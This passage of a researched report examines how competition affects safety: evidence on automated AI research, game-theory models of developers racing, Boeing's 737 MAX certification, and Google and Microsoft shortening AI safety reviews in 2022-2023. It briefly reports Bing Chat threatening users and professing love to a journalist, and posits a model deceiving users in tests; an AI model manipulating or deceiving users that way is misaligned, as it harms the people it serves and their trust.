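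There were so few tasks and experts that the 95% interval for the 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Measured by final score instead of the computing needed to match an expert, the models' performance has shown no sudden change and still doubles roughly every 15 months, so the models are reaching a good answer much sooner but not ending with a much better one. The tasks are also tiny compared with frontier training, since a cluster of 100,000 chips gets through 40 chip-hours in less than two seconds. Good judgement about small experiments may not carry over to choices that take weeks and can't be repeated.

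METR's findings are some evidence against a hard limit in the near future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's staff saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from continuing, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks. OpenAI's experience is partly consistent with this. Its number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown significantly, so the record doesn't show that its researchers could have reached it without more chips.

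### Research or the rest of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2025. They argued that most of the value of AI will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and comparatively little from automating research. By their reading of US statistics, spending on research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity since 1988, while investment in equipment and other capital accounted for about half. They also doubted that research would be automated first, because a researcher's job involves managing long projects, working with other people and handling unfamiliar tools, and a system that can do all that could do most other office jobs.

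The historical figures are a good reason to doubt that a burst of research would transform the economy by itself. They are less useful for predicting what a developer will do, because a company cares about its own market share. A discovery that adds little to national output can still win customers from a rival, and the price cuts described earlier hurt companies selling last year's model most. Anthropic's revenue does come from customers, as Erdil and Barnett would expect, and automated research earns nothing until someone pays for the resulting model. But a company that expects to sell to the whole economy has even more reason to want the best model.

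The remaining disagreement is about order and speed. If *r* is high and experiments don't slow the copies' research much, a developer could gain a large lead by putting copies to work on research first and selling widely later. If either condition fails, it would do better to sell the copies' work across the economy first and use the income to buy more chips.

### Customers and researchers on the same chips

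A developer has to choose between using each chip for research and using it to serve customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has 100,000 chips and each earns $100 a day from customers. Moving 20,000 of them to research for 180 days costs $360 million in lost sales. If this brings the next model forward by 60 days, and the new model lets all 100,000 chips earn $200 a day instead of $100, the developer gains $600 million in extra sales, for a net gain of $240 million.

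If copies do enough of the research to bring the model forward by 120 days with the same chips, the gain doubles to $1.2 billion while the cost stays at $360 million. Automated research makes each research chip more valuable, so the developer has reason to take still more chips from customers until the extra gains run out. Anthropic's heavy spending on research computing fits this pattern, but it includes ordinary training and experiments, so it doesn't measure how much automated research the company did.

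If every developer releases an equally good model 60 days early, competition pushes the price down and much of the $600 million goes to customers. A developer that didn't release early would still be worse off than those that did, since it would be selling an older model at an even lower price.

In the original example, a safety rule that holds back the new model for 30 days costs the developer $300 million. If the rule covers only public release, the developer can still use the model internally during those 30 days, and copies of it can start work on its successor. The developer loses sales but keeps its lead in research. If the rule also restricted internal use, the developer would lose both, so the rule would be much harder to keep.

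## What game theory predicts when developers race

How much a developer loses by being careful depends partly on its rivals. It loses little by testing for an extra month when nobody else is close, but a rival three weeks behind can use that month to take the lead. Game theory studies decisions like this, where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, and researchers have used it to build several models of AI developers racing each other.

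### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and simple model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

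A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The paper calls *e* enmity, and it ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would lose most of its customers to the winner has a high *e*, even if it bears the winner no ill will.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by going just below *s* − *D*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, which is the chance that its own AI turns out safe. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever

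*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply *e* × *s* > *D*.

The leader responds by taking fewer precautions, and both teams keep cutting until *e* × *s* equals *D*. The leader's safety level settles at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D*/*e* exceeds 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, the leader settles at a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower would get 0.2 by undercutting the leader and the same by losing (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader took any more care, the follower would undercut it and win. If *e* is 1, the leader settles at 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

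| Leader's advantage, *D* | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Two equally capable teams end up taking no precautions, so disaster is certain. Both would have preferred complete safety and an even chance of winning, which would be worth 0.75 to each when *e* is 0.5.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

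Armstrong and colleagues calculate average risks by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so capability matters more than risk-taking when µ is high. In every version of the model, a higher µ or a lower *e* makes disaster less likely.

Extra teams usually raise the risk. When all capabilities are public and both µ and *e* are 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks from a third to a sixth. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats several others. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, but with µ at 1 it raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

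Armstrong and colleagues reach the surprising conclusion that risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with enmity (*e*) at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows both. The abstract presents this as a general rule, but the body of the paper shows that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. With both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

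### What the model leaves out

This race happens once and has one winner. AI developers have so far sold competing products side by side, and a company that falls behind can try again with its next model. Second place is therefore worth something, which lowers *e* and should make developers more careful. But a contest that never ends can also keep leads short, which makes developers less careful.

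The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work makes a product better. An office agent that stops emailing the wrong people needs less checking, so its developer can charge more. The assumption better fits work like testing whether an AI system could help someone build a weapon, which does much less for an ordinary customer.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that every team loses everything in a disaster, which gives even a selfish team good reason to fear one. Many real failures would hurt outsiders more than the company responsible, so a developer would have less reason to be careful than the formula implies.

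### When safety sells

The 2013 model does not include customers, courts or regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. They thought the most plausible explanation was that customers, liability law and regulation make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

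Their analysis implies that safety is profitable only under several conditions. Customers must be able to tell which products are safer, and the company must know how safe its own product is. Either the harm must fall on the buyers, or a court or regulator must make the company pay for harm to others. The company must also be able to afford the damages and expect to stay in business long enough for its reputation to matter.

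Askell and colleagues doubted that AI met these conditions well. Buyers can't inspect a neural network, and its developers have trouble predicting its failures. Many of the harms fall on third parties. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would cost far more. If progress is very fast, courts and regulators may act too late. Markets are therefore likely to reward developers for preventing frequent, visible faults, but much less for taking precautions against rare disasters.

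In an invented example, two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless one earns 12. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q* expects to earn 10*q* from being careful and 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*) from being careless. The second amount is larger for every value of *q*, so even complete trust in its rival gives the company no financial reason to be careful.

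Now suppose customers punish a careless company by switching to a careful rival, which cuts the careless company's payoff from 12 to 8. Being careful is then the better choice if *q* is above two thirds. A fine of 4 on every careless company works better, because it also applies when both companies are careless and customers have no careful rival to switch to. The fine cuts the payoff in that case from 4 to 0, so being careful is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will be careful.

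The racing problem depends on an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues conceded may be weak in AI. Late entrants can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes. If speed is worth less than developers think, some of the pressure to race comes from a false belief, and better information could reduce it.

### Races in which developers can react

In models from 2026, developers can respond to one another over time, which changes some of the earlier conclusions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and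 shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability advances.

The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in a single rate, the effective hazard.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the two thresholds | Either racing or restraint |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Restraint, but not permanent racing |

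With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them, both firms would earn more by keeping pace with safety knowledge, but each would race if it expected the other to. Equally matched firms take no precautions in the 2013 model, but here they can restrain each other because each knows that speeding up could restart the race. Restraint also becomes easier as the danger grows, provided the firms recognise it. If both think the risk is small, they will race however much they trust each other.

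Information about rivals can also encourage restraint. If a firm can hide a new model for some months before releasing it, it can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, a long enough delay can make restraint impossible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside developers, as METR's staff have done, could shorten the delay. The two findings are compatible because a follower that knows its rival's capability can tell how far it must cut its precautions to win, whereas a firm that sees its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too.

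In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, the race always ends. If firms detect a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But faster detection can also backfire, because a firm that is unsure whether its rival would ever stop may prefer to wait until it sees the rival stop first.

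Both of these models treat safety knowledge or the danger itself as something firms can't improve by spending money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two identical rivals such as the United States and China, also assumes that the rivals can't change the speed of safety research. Real developers can choose how much to spend on that research.

### Whether one careful developer slows the rest

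*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

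In this model, extra money always brings AGI sooner. It also makes disaster less likely when there are few competitors, because firms can afford more safety work, but more likely in a crowded market. The enormous revenue of 2026 therefore doesn't have to make developers less careful. A firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down, and all of them may end up better off.

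The effect of one lab slowing down depends on how much its rivals slow down in response. In an illustrative example from Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs race through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rule that limits all three labs' research extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one lab adopts the same limit, the others reduce the share of computing they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

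One lab's restraint thus achieves about 27% of what the common rule does. This partly supports Anthropic's argument that pausing alone does not help, but cutting the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would still be very valuable. Rivals' response also depends on how the market divides its rewards, and in some versions of the model a small act of restraint makes them speed up.

Gan also tested requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing for safety, up from 5%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which undoes part of the benefit. A promise to fund safety research may therefore reduce risk less than it appears to if the developer responds by moving faster.

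These percentages depend on Gan's modeling choices and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the labs would use half their computing power for research. Comparing one lab's restraint with a common rule is more informative than either risk figure, though the comparison also depends on those choices.

### What the cases should show

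If the 2013 model is right, developers become less cautious as their leads shrink. Its formula is *s* = *D*/*e*, so a leader that is taking partial precautions halves them when its lead halves. A developer would keep its slowest and most expensive safeguards while it is well ahead, and weaken them when a close rival appears. Its decisions would depend on the lead its managers believe they have, which may differ from the lead that public benchmarks show.

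Game theory predicts that the follower in a race will be less careful than the leader. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. Safety cuts should also spread, because each company that drops a precaution makes keeping it a greater competitive disadvantage for the others.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 times as long. Unsafe steps also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on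 which other factors the analysis included.

Both findings came from exploratory analysis of data from 338 people. The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed, and raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people played unsafely. Players in a short game are also a poor substitute for a company with lawyers, investors and a safety team.

Safeguards that prevent faults customers notice, or that a regulator can enforce, should survive competition better than safeguards against rare harms to outsiders. If a company cuts safety work when it has no close rival, the more likely cause is ordinary cost-cutting, which the racing model doesn't cover. The strongest evidence against the model would be a developer that repeatedly keeps an expensive safety promise with a rival close behind, when neither customers nor the law gives it much reason to.

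## Boeing's 737 MAX: safety engineers in a race with Airbus

The racing models leave open whether a licensing authority and the threat of lawsuits would keep a company careful. Boeing faced both when it developed the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in less than five months, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the decisions behind the aircraft. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and it openly criticizes Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But much of its evidence comes from emails and presentations that Boeing employees wrote before there were any crashes to explain.

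### How the race began

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The head of Boeing's airliner division told employees in January 2011 that the company would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade instead of putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. That spring its chief executive reportedly called Boeing to say that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing gave up the new design. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and pledged to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them updated 737s that Boeing had not yet formally launched.

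One industry analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and an update $3 billion. Boeing could have afforded either, as it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares from 2013 to 2019. But a new aircraft would have reached airlines years after the A320neo.

### The promise that pilots would need no simulator

An airline loses money while its pilots are in training, so Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short course on a computer. Its December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines would cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on Southwest's aircraft alone.

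The promise soon affected the design. The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down.

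A new system that moves the controls by itself is an obvious reason for extra pilot training. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, if they called it a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

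In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer training, which it expected to take about two hours. The Justice Department later concluded that Boeing had obtained this decision by deceiving the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. The chief technical pilot, who also talked at least one airline out of simulator training, wrote to a colleague in 2017 that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". (A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.)

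These documents are unusually direct evidence of commercial pressure, because the employees wrote down the cost they were trying to avoid. They don't show that anyone at Boeing thought MCAS was likely to cause a crash and concealed the risk.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA must approve every new airliner design, but it has too few engineers to check everything itself. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work, as regulators in other countries do. Under the system in force since 2005, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to inspect designs and test results and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether they meet the rules. During the MAX's development, the FAA called these employees authorised representatives. Many also work as the manufacturer's technical experts.

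The FAA is supposed to delegate routine, well-understood items and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own staff. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, so the FAA paid less attention to the software than it otherwise would have.

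Delegation gives the work to people who know the aircraft well, but their employer loses money if they find a serious problem. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about this conflict. Of the more than 520 who took part, 39% said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, four fifths of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The representatives named workload, schedules and their double role among the causes of the pressure.

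The survey is good evidence that pressure was common, but not that it changed any particular decision on the MAX. It covered staff working on a range of airliners, according to BloombergQuint's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*. More than 80% of respondents were confident that they could address concerns about pressure, according to Business Insider, and Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% understood how to report it. But knowing how to report pressure does little to help employees who fear the consequences of reporting it.

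The FAA could have discouraged such pressure with penalties, but those it imposed were small. In December 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing for an initial $12 million, equal to the Southwest discount on 12 aircraft. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on the representatives, both after the crashes, in June 2019 and March 2020.

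### Warnings that did not change the aircraft

The House committee found several occasions on which Boeing's own staff raised a relevant problem.

| Date | What staff found or proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots |
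| February 2013 | An engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading as a check on the sensors | Managers refused, citing cost and the risk of extra pilot training |
| December 2015 | An authorised representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, staff questioned repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns |
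| June 2018 | Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, asked Boeing to halt production because exhausted workers were bypassing procedures | Boeing increased production |

The simulator result was the clearest warning, because FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of it, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require them to. The 2016 concerns also stayed inside the company.

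Money clearly influenced the refusal in 2013. The response in 2016 looks more like poor engineering judgement, since one colleague replied that he didn't think repeated activation was a safety matter. Pierson warned of a different danger, problems in the factory, and the committee found no evidence that these contributed to either crash. He says that when he told the head of the 737 programme that the military would have stopped work, the programme head replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization".

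### Two crashes and what they cost

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

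Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

The grounding lasted 20 months. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The settlement included a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for victims' families, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*. Boeing had estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost $18.6 billion, far more than the settlement.

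Even the largest possible Southwest discount was about 2% of that sum. If simulator training had cost Boeing nothing else, accepting it would have paid off if it cut the chance of such a grounding by more than about two percentage points. The real cost was higher, since other airlines might also have wanted discounts or bought from Airbus, and the training might not have prevented the crashes. But avoiding the training was probably a bad bet even on purely financial grounds.

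The managers saw the discount as the more immediate problem, because Boeing would owe it as soon as it delivered the aircraft, whereas a crash was unlikely and might be years away. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, more than two years before the first fatal crash, Boeing gave the aircraft's chief project engineer restricted stock options for keeping to schedule.

### Other explanations

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, and a draft FAA review in 2019 reached the same conclusion about MCAS. After the House investigation, the FAA said that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", as AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported. Muilenburg admitted to competitive pressure but denied that it ever took priority over safety. Boeing also stressed that the 2021 settlement was based on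 the conduct of two former employees, according to Inside Defense. This is a fair point about the fraud charge, but those employees did not choose the single sensor or write the Southwest contract.

Ordinary engineering failures explain much of what went wrong. The chief project engineer told investigators that when he approved the stronger MCAS, he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. Boeing also did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign. A company with no rival could have made the same mistakes, though a tight schedule makes them harder to catch.

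Pilots and maintenance played a part too. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the tail control. They landed safely, but the captain did not record what they had done. Ethiopia's final accident report in 2022 blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that a proper response by the crew could have saved the aircraft. But three of the four pilots on the fatal flights had thousands of hours on 737s, and Boeing had avoided the training that would have prepared them for this failure.

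Weak regulation is harder to separate from commercial pressure, because companies can pressure regulators as well as their own staff. FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour on a rudder cable issue on the MAX and on lightning protection for the 787. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

The 787's problems also suggest that competition with Airbus wasn't the only cause of Boeing's safety failures. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 after battery fires, and investigators found flawed safety assumptions and poor oversight there too. Many former employees trace Boeing's problems to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, they say, finance counted for more than engineering. The race with Airbus better explains why Boeing rushed to update the 737 and made its promise about training than why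 it was careless more generally.

### What changed, and how it has held up

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too steeply. Pilots must also train in a simulator.

A month later Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and forbids their supervisors from interfering with employees who act on the FAA's behalf. The law also barred the FAA from approving further airliners after 2022 without a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots rank several warnings at once. The FAA had excused the MAX from having such a system, partly because of the expense. When Boeing said it might cancel the MAX 10, its largest version, Congress lifted the deadline and required other safety changes instead. The FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026 after thousands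 of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026).

Boeing broke the 2021 settlement, a legally binding commitment it had made after 346 deaths. Prosecutors had agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied. In January 2024, days before the three years ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The Justice Department later found that Boeing had failed to build a proper compliance programme or to connect it adequately with its safety and quality work. In May 2025 the department nevertheless agreed in principle to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including $445 million more for the victims' families, as PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution* reported. A judge dismissed the case that November.

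Direct control by the FAA lasted longer. The agency took over the final safety checks on each new MAX in 2019 and limited production to 38 a month after the panel failure. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and FAA inspectors took weekly turns at the checks from September 2025 and produced similar findings. The FAA returned the checks to Boeing in July 2026, having already raised the production limit to 47 a month. The similar findings are encouraging about how Boeing builds aircraft, but Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching, and the MAX crashed because of its design. In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that Boeing still needed to pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 production line.

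### What carries over to AI developers

Aviation met most of the conditions under which Askell and colleagues expected safety to benefit companies. It had a licensing authority, a long record of failures and courts that could order companies to pay damages. Boeing still overrode or ignored its safety staff. Like Boeing, AI developers employ the people who test their products, and some have shortened safety reviews when a rival was about to launch. A developer that promises customers a release date or a feature before finishing its tests puts its testers in much the same position as Boeing's engineers after the Southwest contract.

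The case is poor evidence that regulation is useless, though. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year, while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. People also study the MAX because it ended in disaster, so we can't tell from it how often safety staff lose such arguments.

Boeing's engineers could compare a 10-second reaction with a four-second guideline, but an AI tester who finds that a model deceives users in 2% of trials has no agreed limit to cite. No US law requires a developer to get a model certified before selling it, so a tester who is overruled inside the company can't count on a regulator to block the release.

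AI developers can also correct mistakes much faster than Boeing, which needed 20 months to get the MAX back into service. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or replace it within hours. This limits the damage from faults that show up quickly, but it also makes releasing first and fixing later more tempting. It cannot undo harm already done, and it does not help with a model whose weights the developer has published.

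## Safety reviews shortened to meet launch dates, 2022 to 2025

Between 2022 and 2025, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI released AI products after staff raised doubts about the products or the time allowed for testing. Much of the public evidence comes from anonymous employees, but recordings, internal slides and company statements confirm several important points.

### Google's review of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had similar chatbots but had not released them to the general public. In 2020 it judged one of them, Meena, too risky to release, according to three people cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today.

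ChatGPT threatened Google's $149 billion search business, and the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". Khaleej Times, reprinting a New York Times report, described internal slides about Google's planned changes. A fast-track process called the "Green Lane" pushed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Google would also find ways for development teams to review their own work, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Safety and accuracy remained priorities for chatbot search, but for some other products Google would try to reduce hateful or dangerous output rather than prevent it.

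Jen Gennai, who led the group that applied Google's AI principles, told her staff that Google's top lawyer had presented the new policy to research and safety executives as "the company priority," according to a recording that the New York Times reviewed. At a December meeting, she suggested that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, although child safety still required 100%, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Insurance Journal, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

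Employees who tried Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, found serious faults. One wrote that its advice on how to land a plane would often have led to a crash. In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that she removed the recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers of an experiment weren't supposed to decide whether it went ahead. She said she had added risks to the document and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

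Competition explains the timing of Google's decision to accept more risk better than reassurance about safety does. Google's executives met to review their AI plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, too soon to have learned much about its harms. Google may also have concluded that it had been too cautious, because millions of people were using ChatGPT without any obvious disaster. Some employees thought that Bard had passed enough checks and was safer than competing chatbots. The faster pace continued after Bard's launch. Victor reported in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that legal reviews of new Bard features could start and end in a day.

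Google's published AI principles set no minimum testing time or score, so it could release Bard without breaking a specific promise. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. Google had never published its fairness scores and could lower its standard without telling anyone, so "openly narrowed" doesn't fit. Google made a more concrete pledge in 2021, to double its AI ethics team. "Left unfunded" fits that pledge if the employees who described the team as disempowered are right. Layoffs in January 2023 removed at least three people who worked on responsible AI, but without headcounts we can't tell how close Google had come to doubling the team. The company said it was still investing in the work.

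### Microsoft's Bing Chat and its ethics team

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and had early access to GPT-4, so its main target was Google. It told investors that each percentage point of search market share it gained would bring in $2 billion a year, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers put the company's AI principles into practice. It had about 30 people in 2020, and Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022. In a recording that Platformer obtained, vice-president John Montgomery told the team that the pressure from top executives to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high", so many of them would move to other parts of the company. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because "the pressures remain the same". On 6 March 2023, a month after launching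 Bing Chat, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team.

The recording is strong evidence that commercial pressure caused the October cut. ChatGPT can't have been the cause, because OpenAI had not yet released it. The reason for the March dismissals is less clear, since Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people across the company. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, whose head, Natasha Crampton, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. A former member of the dismissed team said that product staff often didn't know how to apply the office's principles.

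Microsoft tested Bing Chat before launch. Its report *The new Bing* (2023) describes working with OpenAI from late summer 2022 to provoke harmful answers from GPT-4, then running several rounds of similar tests on Bing itself. Microsoft also limited the first release to people on a waiting list. Bing Chat nevertheless made threatening comments to users in February 2023, and told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the first week, acknowledged that chats of 15 or more questions could produce responses in a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft later limited the length of chats. It also reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up that week, so the problem was hard to see from the ratings.

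Microsoft had received earlier warnings. Fortune (2023) found a complaint dated 23 November 2022 about a chatbot called Sydney, which Microsoft confirmed was a forerunner of Bing Chat. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that the model might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

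Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there and later confirmed it, but the claim that the board had not cleared the test rests on the magazine's interviews and documents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already described the test to the New York Times in 2024, in an article that the NZ Herald carried. He said the board rarely seemed to slow anything down.

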